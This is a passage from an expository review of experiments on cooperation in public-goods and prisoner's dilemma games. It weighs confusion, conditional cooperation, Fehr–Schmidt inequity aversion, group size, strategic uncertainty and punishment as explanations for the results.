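Growing pessimism about partners' first moves doesn't directly explain this. Someone who wants to cooperate if her partner does can include that in her plan even if she thinks her partner probably won't, because it can lower her payoff only if her partner cooperates. So people seem to have changed how they wanted to respond to cooperation, as well as how much cooperation they expected.

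Expectations played some part, as people who expected others to return cooperation were more likely to be conditional cooperators. The odds that a person would choose a conditionally cooperative plan fell by about 21% a round, and still fell by about 16% a round after adjusting for these expectations.

Andreozzi and colleagues suggest three reasons. Selfish players may have learned that returning a stranger's cooperation earned them nothing. Fair-minded players may have discovered that many others would not return cooperation, and decided that those people didn't deserve cooperation either. Or players may have cooperated early on in case they met the same people again, and stopped as the end approached.

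To test the fair-minded reason, Andreozzi and colleagues showed some participants their partner's complete plan, so they could see whether the partner would have returned cooperation. This made no clear difference to how fast conditional cooperation declined. The researchers take this as a sign that learning about payoffs mattered more, but think a combination of the three reasons is likely.

Their result conflicts with Fischbacher and Gächter's finding that the tables looked the same before and after ten rounds. One difference is that people in Trento filled in their plans ten times and saw the result each time, so they had more chance to learn what their plans earned and perhaps more reason to reconsider them. If so, a table filled in once may record a first impression of the game instead of a settled preference.

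### Why contributions recover after a restart

In 1988, James Andreoni reported that contributions rose again when he unexpectedly restarted the game after they had fallen. The learning explanation does not easily account for this, because people who had learned that contributing costs money should not have forgotten it when the experimenter announced a new game. Andreoni later attributed the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness". On this view, a restart gives disappointed cooperators a reason to try again.

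Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, reproduced the restart effect and then removed possible causes of it. The restart no longer raised contributions when players could not see what the others contributed. Burton-Chellew concludes that people contribute after a restart to influence the rest of the group. A selfish player has reason to do this if she thinks contributing early will encourage the others to contribute and raise her own earnings later.

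This is good evidence against simple altruism, since a hidden contribution helps the group as much as a visible one. It is weaker evidence against conditional cooperation, because a fair-minded player may also want to show the others that she is willing to start again, and may see little point in contributing if nobody will notice. Fair-minded players and payoff maximisers both want to influence the group, so hiding contributions doesn't distinguish between them.

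The restart effect also appeared when players knew that the other members were computers, which suggests confusion instead, because there was nobody to help or encourage. So the recovery doesn't refute the learning explanation, but that explanation has to allow for players regaining mistaken hopes about what contributing will earn. If players steadily learned the right answer and kept to it, contributions would not recover.

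### Cooperation that fades over months

Laboratory games usually last less than an hour. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed a group dilemma in Sierra Leone for five years. They studied 1,589 groups of borrowers, typically with five members, who were jointly responsible for repaying a loan in monthly instalments. If a group didn't repay in full, every member lost access to future loans. Each member therefore wanted the loan repaid, but preferred the others to pay more of it.

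Repayment declined during each loan and recovered when the group began another. Among groups that took another loan, the share of the scheduled amount paid on time fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month, then rose by 4.2 points when the new loan began. The decline was faster in later loans. The pattern also appeared among the groups that received five loans, so a change in which groups were taking part does not fully explain it.

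Sabin and colleagues argue that neither learning nor calculated self-interest explains this pattern well. If borrowers had learned that they could get away with paying less, they would not have gone back to paying more with each new loan. Many also paid most of a loan and then lost access to credit by not finishing, which would be a poor choice for someone trying to maximise their own gain. In interviews, borrowers described members who had become "relaxed" or "tired of paying". The researchers conclude that the motivation to cooperate fades and that restarts, when staff remind borrowers of their responsibilities, temporarily restore it.

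Lack of money is another possible reason, since a group has fresh cash when a new loan begins. To check this, the researchers also measured how promptly groups made any payment, however small. This measure followed much the same pattern, recovering by an average of 2.9 points at each restart.

Unlike players in a linear public-goods game, a borrower who pays too little may lose a valuable future loan, so even a selfish borrower often has good reason to contribute. In the laboratory game, contributing less always earns a player more in that round, so a fall in contributions brings her closer to the most profitable choice. The borrowers' payments fell even when this left them worse off. Fatigue of this kind could also explain some of the decline in laboratory games, but it would not explain why contributions fall faster when players see their own payoffs.

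## What do people do when the rest of the group are computers?

Contributing in a public-goods game usually costs a player money but benefits the other members. If the other members are computer programs and nobody collects their earnings, contributing still costs her money but helps no one else, so it can't make the outcome fairer. If the programs also ignore what she does, contributing can't encourage them to contribute either. A payoff maximiser and a fair-minded player who understand the game should therefore both contribute nothing, and researchers usually attribute whatever people still contribute to confusion about the payoffs.

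### How much of the usual contribution remains

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had 52 University of Arizona students play ten rounds with an MPCR of 0.5. Twenty of them played in groups of four people. The other 32 each played with three computers and knew it. Before every decision, the experimenters showed them how much the computers would contribute that round and reminded them that their own choices would not affect that amount.

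Students contributed 52.8% of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6% when playing with computers. Houser and Kurzban conclude that confusion accounts for 54% of contributions in the game with people. They acknowledge that some students may have contributed to save the experimenters money or to avoid looking greedy, or may not have believed the instructions.

With computers, people's contributions fell from 46% of their tokens in the first round to 14% in the last. With other people, they fell only from 62% to 51%. Houser and Kurzban infer that falling confusion can explain the whole decline in the human groups. But they assume that people are equally confused in both settings, so that the difference between the settings is what people contributed for social reasons. That difference rose from 16% of their tokens to 37%, and it would be surprising if people became that much more generous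 in ten rounds. The study had only five human groups, and they may have been unusual, since contributions in such games normally fall much further.

Ferraro and Vossler (2010), in *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, made it easier to compare playing with people and playing with computers. Each person in a human group had a "twin" who played with three computers, which repeated, round by round, the contributions of the other three people in the human group (Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler, *Can public goods experiments inform policy?*, 2005). Both twins therefore saw the same contributions, and differed only in whether they were playing with people. Each person playing with computers also had a sealed envelope listing the computers' choices, which she could open at the end to check that they had not depended on hers.

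The experiment had 160 students at Georgia State University, 25 rounds and a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.5. Students contributed 32.5% of their money when grouped with people and 16.8% when grouped with computers, about 52% as much. In the last round, those grouped with computers still contributed 10%.

The human players' contributions fell during the game, mainly because they were following the computers' contributions, which were copied from human groups whose contributions had fallen. Players who don't know which contribution earns them the most may take other members' contributions as a hint. Ferraro and Vossler conclude that confusion does not fade with repetition. This conflicts with the idea that people steadily learn from their own payoffs, although the black-box experiments show that people can learn this way when they have no one else's contributions to follow.

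The other half of contributions can't be attributed entirely to fairness, because replacing people with computers also removes some self-interested contributions. In a repeated game with people, a selfish player may contribute early on to encourage the others, but she has no reason to do this with computers.

Cotten and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment, in which 53 students made ten separate decisions without feedback between them. Students contributed 35% of their tokens when grouped with people and 27% when grouped with computers, about three-quarters as much. They also fitted a standard model of altruism to these choices. Depending on the version of the model, it estimated that students would give up 5 to 15 cents to raise another person's earnings by a dollar, and 4 to 16 cents to do the same for a computer. Presumably the students did not care how much the computers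 earned, so the model must have been measuring something other than altruism.

Raising the marginal per-capita return (MPCR) from 0.4 to 0.8 led students to contribute 4.7 more of their 25 tokens when playing with people and 5.0 more when playing with computers. Inequity aversion predicts that people will contribute more at a higher MPCR, but the students did so even when there were no other people whose payoffs they could compare with their own.

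### Matching what computers contribute

Much of the evidence for conditional cooperation comes from tables of planned contributions like the one Fischbacher and colleagues used in Zurich. Economists call asking people for their plans in advance the strategy method. Players don't have to guess what the others will do, so researchers won't mistake pessimism about the others for selfishness.

In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West gave people the usual instructions, then told them they would play with three computers that chose at random. The participants divided into the same types as people do in human groups. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half were conditional cooperators, who were more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game. People who cooperated more with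 computers also tended to cooperate more with humans. Burton-Chellew said in a University of Oxford statement, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), that many conditional cooperators seemed to think generosity would make them money.

That experiment had only 72 participants, who filled in the table only for computers. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, had 845 people in Lausanne fill in one table for human partners and another for computers. In some sessions the two tables appeared side by side. Participants also had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were in a group with only the computer.

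With human partners, 76% of participants were conditional cooperators and 10% entered only zeros, compared with 69% and 17% with computers. Just 7% cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, as a fair-minded person who understood the game would. That figure leaves out anyone who gave computers much less than people but more than nothing. But the average contribution only fell from 6.8 to 6.0 out of 20 units, so few participants can have given computers much less. Of those who gave anything to people, 24% entered the same amounts for computers in all 21 rows.

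The layout of the table might encourage people to enter rising numbers. To see how much this mattered, the researchers gave 64 participants tables already filled with zeros. With computer partners, leaving the zeros in place would have earned a participant the most money, but 45 of the 64 changed them, and 37 of those 45 entered a conditionally cooperative schedule.

| Experiment | Type of decision | Contributions with people | Contributions with computers | Share remaining with computers |
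|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houser and Kurzban | 10 rounds | 52.8% | 28.6% | 54% |
| Ferraro and Vossler | 25 rounds | 32.5% | 16.8% | 52% |
| Cotten and colleagues | 10 decisions without feedback | 35% | 27% | About 75% |
| Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin | Table filled in once for each kind of partner | 34% | 30% | 89% |

People grouped with computers contributed a larger share of the usual amount when they decided without feedback than when they played many rounds. This may be partly because players in a repeated game have a selfish reason to encourage human partners. Players may also need some experience before they treat computers differently from people.

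In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment on feedback, participants made one decision with three computers that chose at random before the rounds with people, and another afterwards. Each time they entered a single contribution instead of filling in a table, so no list of possible averages prompted them to match. Burton-Chellew and Guérin report widespread confusion, based on these tests and participants' answers to later questions.

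### Why people seem to respond differently in pairs

In the two-player experiment at Zhejiang University, people who knew they were playing a computer and played a long game cooperated as much with the extortionate programs as with the generous ones. McAvoy and colleagues infer that people care about fairness towards other people but not towards machines. In group experiments, most people still cooperate when they know their partners are machines. Burton-Chellew and colleagues infer from this that fairness was not the main reason they cooperated with people.

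Both inferences can be right, because the most profitable choice is different in the two games. A player who knows that her partners are machines still has to work out which choice earns the most. Cooperating earns the most against the extortionate program, so a player who hasn't worked this out cooperates too little. In the public-goods game, the most profitable choice is to contribute nothing, so every mistake is a contribution above zero and looks like generosity. As people played more rounds, they cooperated more with the extortionate program and contributed less in groups with computers, moving towards the most profitable choice in both games.

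The two-player result is also about the difference in how much students cooperated with two programs. Confusion that reduced cooperation equally with both would not change that difference, so students could have been quite confused even after the difference disappeared.

The effect of disclosure makes the two inferences harder to reconcile. Disclosure made a difference in the long two-player games even though the payoffs stayed the same, so confusion about the payoffs can't fully explain why people refused extortion.

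Students were more willing to cooperate with the extortionate program when they were told it was a program. Some researchers defend the fairness explanation in groups by suggesting that people carry their social habits over to computers, but in that case the students should have resisted the program as they would a greedy person.

Experience could explain some of this conflict. In 60-round games, even students who knew about the program cooperated more with the generous one. In Blonski and colleagues' experiment, the difference between how people treated humans and programs grew as they played more games. Perhaps people bring social habits to a machine and drop them with practice. If so, a table filled in only once would record their behaviour before it changed. Researchers could test this by having people fill in the table for computers many times and showing them the results. But some contributions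 in Ferraro and Vossler's experiment lasted for 25 rounds, so practice may not change everyone's behaviour.

### Whether matching is a mistake

*Conditional cooperation* (2016) is a blog post replying to Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, by an economist who had run similar experiments. It calls their reasoning circular, because they assume that people misunderstand the payoffs but understand that their partners are computers. People deal with public goods all the time, while cooperating with a computer is strange, so participants may have understood the game and paid little attention to the statement about computers.

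The Lausanne experiment makes this less likely, because people could hardly miss the difference between two tables shown side by side. But they may not have thought through what playing with a computer meant.

A related reply is that everyday life has made cooperation such a strong habit that people cooperate even when nobody benefits. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin cite a study in which people who said they treated computers like humans cooperated more with them. Habit could explain this result, but so could confusion, if confused players look to their partners for guidance whether those partners are people or computers.

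They add that if habit explains what people do with computers, it may also explain what they do with strangers in a laboratory. The tables would then not show how much a person cares about the other members of her group. This is a good objection to using the tables to measure fairness. But a habit of matching others could still make people cooperate in everyday life, where somebody does benefit, so it would be misleading to call the habit a mere mistake.

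Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, tested whether people match others blindly. They point out that copying others is a useful rule for handling the many requests for time and money people get in daily life. Their participants filled in tables for four games, including the usual game and one in which a player earned the most by contributing 7 of her 20 tokens, whatever the others did.

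Suppose the others contribute 3 tokens each in this second game. If she matches them instead of contributing 7, she earns £0.48 less and each of the others earns £1.60 less. If the others contribute 12 each, matching them instead of contributing 7 costs her £0.75 and earns each of them £2.00 more. A player who copies without thinking would match in both cases.

About a quarter of participants, whom Fallucchi and colleagues call strong conditional cooperators, matched the others almost exactly in the usual game. In the other games, most of these cooperators matched only when doing so raised the group's total earnings. When matching would have left everyone worse off, they chose the amount that earned them the most. They evidently understood the payoffs, so confusion doesn't explain their behaviour.

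Inequity aversion doesn't explain it well either. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a person who matches in the usual game must have a β (how much she minds being ahead) above 0.6, and Fehr and Schmidt assume that her α (how much she minds being behind) is at least as high. If the others contribute 3 tokens each in the second game, such a person would contribute at most 4 or 5, because contributing 7 would leave her £1.12 behind each of them. Someone who minds being ahead but hardly minds being behind would contribute 7, and Blanco and colleagues did find people who minded being ahead more than being behind. Fallucchi and colleagues think a social norm of cooperation is the best explanation.

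All participants in the experiment played with people, so it doesn't show whether strong conditional cooperators would follow this norm with computers. People who increase their contributions when others do, but don't match them closely, may also be more confused.

### Telling people what pays

If people contribute because they don't know that contributing nothing pays best, telling them so should reduce contributions. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) tested this in the Munich experiment, reported in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*. They looked at both repeated play and the tables people filled in beforehand. Of the 45 people who had read which choice would earn them the most, and why, 67% were conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of the 48 who got only the usual instructions.

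If people contributed because they were confused, the extra explanation should have reduced contributions a lot, and there was no sign of a large fall. But the explanation did not significantly improve people's answers to a quiz about the payoffs, so it may not have taught them much. The samples were also small. The researchers calculate that they could reliably detect only a fall of about 3.8 tokens or more, from an average of 9.2, in what people contributed without knowing what the others would give.

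Longer instructions don't always improve understanding. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, 43% of online participants who read short instructions could identify both the best choice for themselves and the best choice for the group, compared with 32% of those who read long instructions with numerical examples.

Cotten and colleagues had more success with instructions that described the decision as a voluntary contribution to a public good and said that giving nothing was perfectly reasonable. Of 25 students, 22 identified the most profitable choice. Yet contributions began at about 50% and were still about 40% in the tenth round. This was a classroom exercise with no comparison group, but it suggests that people can know which choice earns them the most and still contribute.

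A larger comparison also suggests that confusion is not the main reason people cooperate. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, only 44% of people in a contribution game could identify the choice that would earn them the most. A second, similar game let people take money out of a common fund. Across the two games, people who knew which choice would earn them the most cooperated only about 7% less than people who did not. The difference should have been much larger if confusion were the main reason.

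Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that ran the two-player experiment at Zhejiang, used both extra training and computer partners in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. Participants had to answer every question in a quiz correctly before playing. They then contributed significantly more with people than with computers, and the proportions of conditional cooperators, free riders and other types also differed. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences matter more than confusion when people play with each other, and suggest that social norms may explain most of what people still gave to computers.

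In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) disagreed about how much confusion the training had removed. They point out that the share of players who seem confused depends on which question they are asked. When Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others contributed 30 units in total, at most 4% answered incorrectly. But in their second experiment, 74% wrongly said that the most profitable contribution depended on what the others gave.

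A player can work out that giving zero is best when the others give 30, yet not realise that it is always best. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people may also think their choice can influence what others do in the same round. The 2016 blog post, by contrast, complains that a person who answers "yes" to this question may understand the game perfectly well but not think like a free rider. "No" is still the right answer, since the question is explicitly about how to earn the most, but someone who cares about the group could easily answer a different question.

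Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group that received ordinary instructions, so they couldn't show that the training had reduced confusion. They also note that people still contributed substantial amounts to computers. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues argue that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

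An experiment with both human and computer partners could compare ordinary instructions with a plain statement that a player earns the most by contributing nothing. If people contribute to computers out of confusion, the statement should bring those contributions close to zero. If they follow a norm out of habit, many should keep contributing even though they know it costs them money and helps nobody.

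## Why might fairness count for less as groups grow?

In pairs, many people gave up money by refusing to cooperate with an extortionate partner. In groups, much of the fall in contributions seems to come from selfish players learning which choices earn them more. McAvoy and colleagues suggest that both findings can hold, because fairness may matter less in larger groups. They point out that a single member of a group has less effect on the others and can punish an unfair member only by withholding cooperation from everybody.

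McAvoy and colleagues suggest that fairness may count for less as groups grow, but they did not test this on groups. The suggestion could mean that people in a group care less about fairness, or that they care just as much but can do less about it. Their reasons support the second reading, since they concern what a player can achieve rather than what she wants.

### What refusing to cooperate does in a group

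In the usual four-player public-goods game, three full contributors end with 24 units each and a free rider with 44. If one contributor stops contributing in protest, she and the free rider end with 36 each, and the two remaining contributors end with 16 each.

Her protest lowers the payoffs of the free rider and each remaining contributor by 8 units, so two-thirds of the harm falls on people who did nothing wrong. In a group of ten, the share would be eight-ninths. Her protest also replaces one inequality with another, because she is no longer 20 units behind the free rider but is now 20 ahead of each of the two contributors.

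In the public-goods game, a fair-minded player who protests also earns 12 units more by doing so, and a selfish player who has just understood the payoffs would act the same way. A student who refuses to cooperate with an extortionate program loses money, so her refusal can be evidence that she cares about fairness.

A player in a pair knows who defected, but in a group she may know only that somebody did, or how many did. An equal outcome may also be harder to identify. If the others contribute 20, 10 and nothing, she could reasonably match the average, the most generous member or the least generous one.

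Economists also disagree about whom a player in a group compares herself with. Fehr and Schmidt assume that she compares herself with each of the others separately. In a model by Bolton and Ockenfels, which they discuss, she compares herself only with the group's average. Suppose she earns 30 while two others earn 20 and 40. She earns the average, so she has nothing to object to in Bolton and Ockenfels's model, but in Fehr and Schmidt's she minds both differences. The models hardly differ on this when there are only two players.

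### How many free riders a fair-minded group can bear

For a group of n players, Fehr and Schmidt write the satisfaction of player i as

U = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where xᵢ is her own payoff and each sum runs over all the other players j. She adds up how far she is behind each player who has more, and how far she is ahead of each player who has less. Then she divides both totals by the number of other players. With two players, this is the formula from before.

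Dividing by the number of other players keeps the overall weight of fairness the same in groups of any size, so the model assumes that people care no less about fairness in a larger group. But the division also makes each comparison count for less as the group grows. A player who is 8 units behind one person and level with everyone else loses 8α in a pair but only α in a group of nine.

In the linear public-goods game, a player contributes nothing whatever the others do if her β is below 1 − MPCR. Suppose k players are of this kind. The others can keep contributing, as an equilibrium, only if each of them satisfies

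k/(n − 1) < (MPCR + β − 1)/(α + β)

The left side is the share of free riders among the other players a contributor faces. A higher α makes the right side smaller, because contributors then care more about earning less than the free riders.

With an MPCR of 0.75 and α = β = 0.6, the right side is 0.35/1.2, or about 0.29. One free rider among three others (0.33) exceeds this limit, but one among four others (0.25) does not. So contributors can tolerate one free rider only in groups of five or more, and two only in groups of eight or more.

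The payoffs show why the fifth player matters. Each player again has 20 units, one contributes nothing, and a contributor is considering whether to stop as well:

| | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|
| Her payoff if she contributes | 45 | 60 |
| Her satisfaction if she contributes | 41 | 57 |
| Her payoff if she stops | 50 | 65 |
| Her satisfaction if she stops | 42 | 56 |

In both groups, she gains 5 units if she stops contributing and is 20 units behind the free rider if she keeps contributing. But in the larger group, stopping puts her ahead of three contributors instead of two, and the free rider is one of four people she compares herself with instead of one of three.

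A larger group is also more likely to contain a free rider in the first place. If 90% of people are fair-minded in this way and the rest are selfish, 19% of pairs contain at least one selfish player, compared with 61% of groups of nine. The two effects work against each other, and which of them wins depends on how common fair-minded people are. The table gives the chance that a randomly formed group has few enough free riders for the others to keep contributing, assuming that everyone knows how many there are:

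| Share of fair-minded people | 2 players | 4 players | 5 players | 9 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| 70% | 49% | 24% | 53% | 46% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 92% | 95% |

Going from two players to four makes things worse in every row, because neither group can bear a single free rider. Beyond that, a mostly fair-minded population does better in larger groups. So inequity aversion doesn't imply that cooperation must always get harder as groups grow. (The MPCR is the same in every column, so a contribution also does more good in total in the larger groups.)

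Most experiments use a lower MPCR, at which fewer free riders are enough to end contributions. At 0.5, the right side of the condition can never exceed 0.25, so a single free rider in a group of four ends all contributions. Fehr and Schmidt assume, from results in ultimatum games, that 40% of people have a β above 0.5. All four members of a group would then be fair-minded enough only 2.56% of the time. They compare this with the last round of public-goods games from several studies, in which 73% of 1,042 participants contributed nothing. The model fits these participants, as would a model in which everyone is purely selfish, but it leaves the contributions of many of the others unexplained.

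### Repeated dilemmas with up to ten players

To isolate the effect of group size, experimenters have to keep the other incentives the same. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) kept them the same for a selfish player across groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas that lasted a minute on average and ended at a random time. They could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and could see on screen what share of their group was cooperating.

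In the basic version, a player's payoff depended on the share f of the other players who cooperated. A cooperator earned 14f + 6(1 − f) and a defector earned 18f + 10(1 − f). Whatever the group size, everyone therefore got 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, while a lone defector got 18 and a lone cooperator got 6. Group size also did not change how likely another round had to be for selfish players to sustain cooperation.

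Averaged over this and two other sets of payoffs, cooperation still fell from 57.2% in pairs to 13.2% in groups of nine, dropping with each increase in group size. Groups of four or more rarely or never got all their members to cooperate at once. As players gained experience, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three between the first seven games and the last seven, but it did not rise in larger groups.

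Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty, a player's doubt about whether the others will cooperate. Suppose she thinks each of the others has an independent 80% chance of cooperating in the first round. The chance that they all do is 80% in a pair, 51% in a group of four and 17% in a group of nine. Cooperation is therefore much riskier for her in a larger group, even if she trusts each player just as much.

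In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) tested this idea more directly by varying both group size and the cost of cooperating. Every player got $20 if the whole group cooperated and $11 if nobody did. Cooperating reduced a player's payoff in that round by either $9 or $1, depending on the version, whatever the others did. A cooperator benefited from the others' cooperation only if all of them cooperated. After each round there was a 75% chance of another.

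In the $9 version, a player who opens with cooperation gives up $9 for certain. If all the others also cooperate, she can expect three more rounds in which she earns $20 instead of $11, a gain of $27. So cooperation is worth trying if she thinks the chance that all the others cooperate is at least 9/27, or one in three. In a pair, only one other person has to cooperate, but in a group of four, three others do, so each of them must be at least 69% likely to cooperate, because 0.69³ is about one-third.

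The researchers chose the costs so that the same two thresholds would come up in groups of different sizes. The table shows cooperation in the last five of 20 games:

| Cost of cooperating | Players | How likely each other player must be to cooperate | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 2 | 33% | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| $9 | 4 | 69% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
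| $1 | 4 | 33% | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| $1 | 10 | 69% | 35.7% | 18.5% |

At either cost of cooperating, groups of four cooperated much less than pairs. But groups of four with the low cost cooperated about as much in later rounds as pairs with the high cost, as the thresholds predict, and considerably more often in the first round. So groups of four can still cooperate if the cost is low.

The threshold alone does not explain how much groups cooperated, since groups of ten cooperated more than groups of four with the same threshold and a higher cost. Boczoń and colleagues found that more people cooperated unconditionally when the cost was low, and they note that concern for others may be part of the reason.

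Some participants changed group size halfway through the session. When people moved from fours to pairs, opening cooperation jumped from 18% to 60%. When people moved from pairs to fours, it fell gradually, to 17% by the last game. The same people cooperated more in pairs than in fours, which fits a change in what they expected from others better than a difference in character.

### Lost fairness or more uncertainty?

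In both experiments, full cooperation is profitable and gives everyone the same payoff, so fair-minded and selfish players both have reason to cooperate. A selfish player would cooperate less in a larger group because she is less sure that the others will cooperate. The decline in cooperation is therefore not evidence that people care less about fairness in larger groups, though it doesn't rule that out.

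Martínez-Martínez and Normann also surveyed participants about their preferences. People who described themselves as more trusting cooperated more, and people who were more willing to take risks cooperated less. Altruism and a tendency to return good or bad treatment made no significant difference. This suggests that expectations mattered more than kindness, but the test is indirect because they did not report whether these traits mattered more in small groups than in large ones.

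Their design also kept the incentives constant only for selfish players. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a fair-minded player's incentives changed a great deal with group size. Suppose she plays the basic version once and expects all the others to cooperate. If she defects in a pair, she gets 18 and her partner gets 6, so she is 12 ahead. If she defects in a group of nine, she still gets 18 but is only 5 ahead of each of the others, who get 13 because seven of the eight people they each depend on still cooperate.

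Cooperating would earn her 14 and put her level with everyone. She prefers that in a pair if 18 − 12β is less than 14, and in a group of nine if 18 − 5β is less than 14. The same calculation for every group size gives:

| Players | Lone defector's lead over each cooperator | β needed to prefer cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 0.71 |
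| 9 | 5.0 | 0.80 |

Fehr and Schmidt assume that 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and nobody has a higher one. Fairness alone would lead those 40% to cooperate in a pair, but it would not lead any of them to cooperate in a group of six or nine. This illustrates the first of McAvoy and colleagues' reasons. In a larger group, each player does less harm to each of the others, so even someone with the same sense of fairness has less reason to cooperate. This could explain some of the fall from 57% to 13%.

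This can't be the explanation in the experiment by Boczoń and colleagues. A single defector there reduces every cooperator's payoff to $2, however many there are, and gets $29 herself in the high-cost version. She is $27 ahead of each cooperator in both pairs and groups of four, and the β needed to prefer cooperating is one-third in both. Opening cooperation still fell from 50.3% in pairs to 3.5% in groups of four. This is better evidence for uncertainty, because the group grew while the temptation to defect and the unfairness of doing so stayed the same.

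The researchers then let groups of four chat before each game in the high-cost version. First-round cooperation was below 1% without chat and 95% with it, and cooperation in later rounds reached 80%. People in groups of four were evidently willing to cooperate once they had reason to believe the others would.

Chat might do more than reduce uncertainty, since people may feel friendlier after talking, or bound by their promises. To test the limits of its effect, Boczoń and colleagues lowered the chance of another round to one-half. At that value, a selfish player who is certain the others will cooperate expects $40 whether she cooperates throughout or defects at once, so any doubt about them makes defecting the better choice. The effect of chat disappeared. If chat had worked mainly by making people care about each other, some of the effect should have remained.

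In standard public-goods games, larger groups sometimes contribute more than smaller ones. Martínez-Martínez and Normann describe an experiment by Diederich and colleagues, with 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100, in which larger groups contributed more. In another they describe, by Nosenzo and colleagues, groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the marginal per-capita return (MPCR) was low, and less when it was high. At the same MPCR, a contribution does more total good in a larger group, which could appeal to generous people. It is also harder for people in a larger group to learn that contributing costs them money.

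### Where fairness still shows with three or more players

People still care about fairness when a third person joins. In *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Riedl and Výrašteková (2002) had one player propose how to divide about $20 among herself and two responders. If either responder refused, the proposer got nothing. Each of the 44 responders marked every possible offer he would accept, which showed how his answer depended on both responders' shares.

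The researchers expected an equal split to be less obvious with three players, but it was still the most common offer. Proposers offered the two responders a combined 57% of the money on average, and 60 of the 66 offers gave both responders the same amount. Proposers need not have been generous to do this, because an equal split also earned them the most on average, given the offers responders were willing to accept.

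The responders' choices are more informative, because refusing an offer usually cost them money. About half of them looked only at their own share and accepted anything above some minimum. The rest also considered the other responder's share. Some refused when it was too small, and others when it was too large.

The researchers also varied how one responder's refusal affected the other. In one version the other responder also lost his share, in another he kept it, and in a third he received the refuser's share as well. People accepted 55% of the possible offers in the first two versions and 63% in the third. They were less willing to punish the proposer when doing so would put the other responder far ahead of them.

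So side effects on a third person matter, as McAvoy and colleagues' second reason requires, but in a different way. People were not noticeably more reluctant to refuse when refusing harmed an innocent responder, but they were when it greatly benefited him. Existing models of inequity aversion did not explain these choices well, and only one of the 44 responders behaved entirely as one of these models predicts.

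People seem to care less about being fair to someone who has no say. Riedl and Výrašteková describe earlier experiments in which a proposer divided money among herself, a responder and a third person who could only watch. Neither the proposer nor the responder seemed to care how much the third person got. In another experiment, proposers readily left out one of the responders when they could earn more by doing so, and the remaining responder did not punish them.

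In a *dictator game*, one player decides how much to give the others, who have no say, so the decider does not have to guess what anyone else will do. According to *Inequalities between Others Do Matter* (2016), a comparison of many such games found that people gave away more when there were several recipients than when there was one. We would expect the opposite if people cared less about others in larger groups, but the increase may just reflect the larger number of recipients.

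The same paper reports two experiments, with 148 and 305 participants, on whether people also care about inequality among others. In the four-player games, a participant chose between two ways of dividing money among herself and three other people. The researchers estimated how much weight she gave to her own payoff, the others' average payoff, the gaps between herself and the others, and the gaps among the others. Someone who gave the gaps among the others a weight of −0.2 would give up one unit of her own payoff to reduce the average gap among them by five units.

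An estimated 43% of participants in the first experiment and 74% in the second disliked inequality among the other players. Fehr and Schmidt's model leaves this motive out, since it counts only the gaps between a player and everyone else. Including it improved the predictions modestly, by 2.3 percentage points for the four-player games in the first experiment and by 4.2 points in the second. So people in groups may have a fairness motive that cannot exist in a pair. But these participants decided alone and only once per game, so the result does not show what they would do in a repeated game where others can take advantage of them.

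### Punishing one person at a time

If fairness counts for less in groups because people cannot direct their anger at the right person, it should count for more when they can. In Fehr and Gächter's (1999) *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, players saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to reduce any other member's earnings. They punished free riders heavily, although it cost them money and brought them no material benefit, and they punished more the further someone fell short of what the group contributed.

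Fehr and Schmidt describe how the option to punish affected contributions in groups of four with an MPCR of 0.4. In the last round, roughly 80% of players contributed everything when punishment was possible, while the same people mostly contributed little or nothing when it was not. Group size was the same in both cases, so size alone cannot be what keeps fairness from having an effect.

The 80% were not all acting fairly, however. A selfish player also contributes if she expects to lose more by being punished. The evidence of a social motive comes from the people who punish, and there need not be many of them. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, one person can be enough to make the whole group contribute, provided that her β is at least 1 − MPCR and that taking a dollar from a free rider costs her less than

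α / ((n − 1)(1 + α))

dollars. With α = 1.5, she is willing to pay up to 60 cents in a pair, 20 cents in a group of four and 7.5 cents in a group of nine. The amount falls because the free rider is only one of the people she compares herself with, and because paying leaves her further behind everyone who doesn't pay. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high α, though, and several punishers can share the cost. Fehr and Schmidt expected that a moderate change in group size would make no difference to cooperation when punishment is possible.

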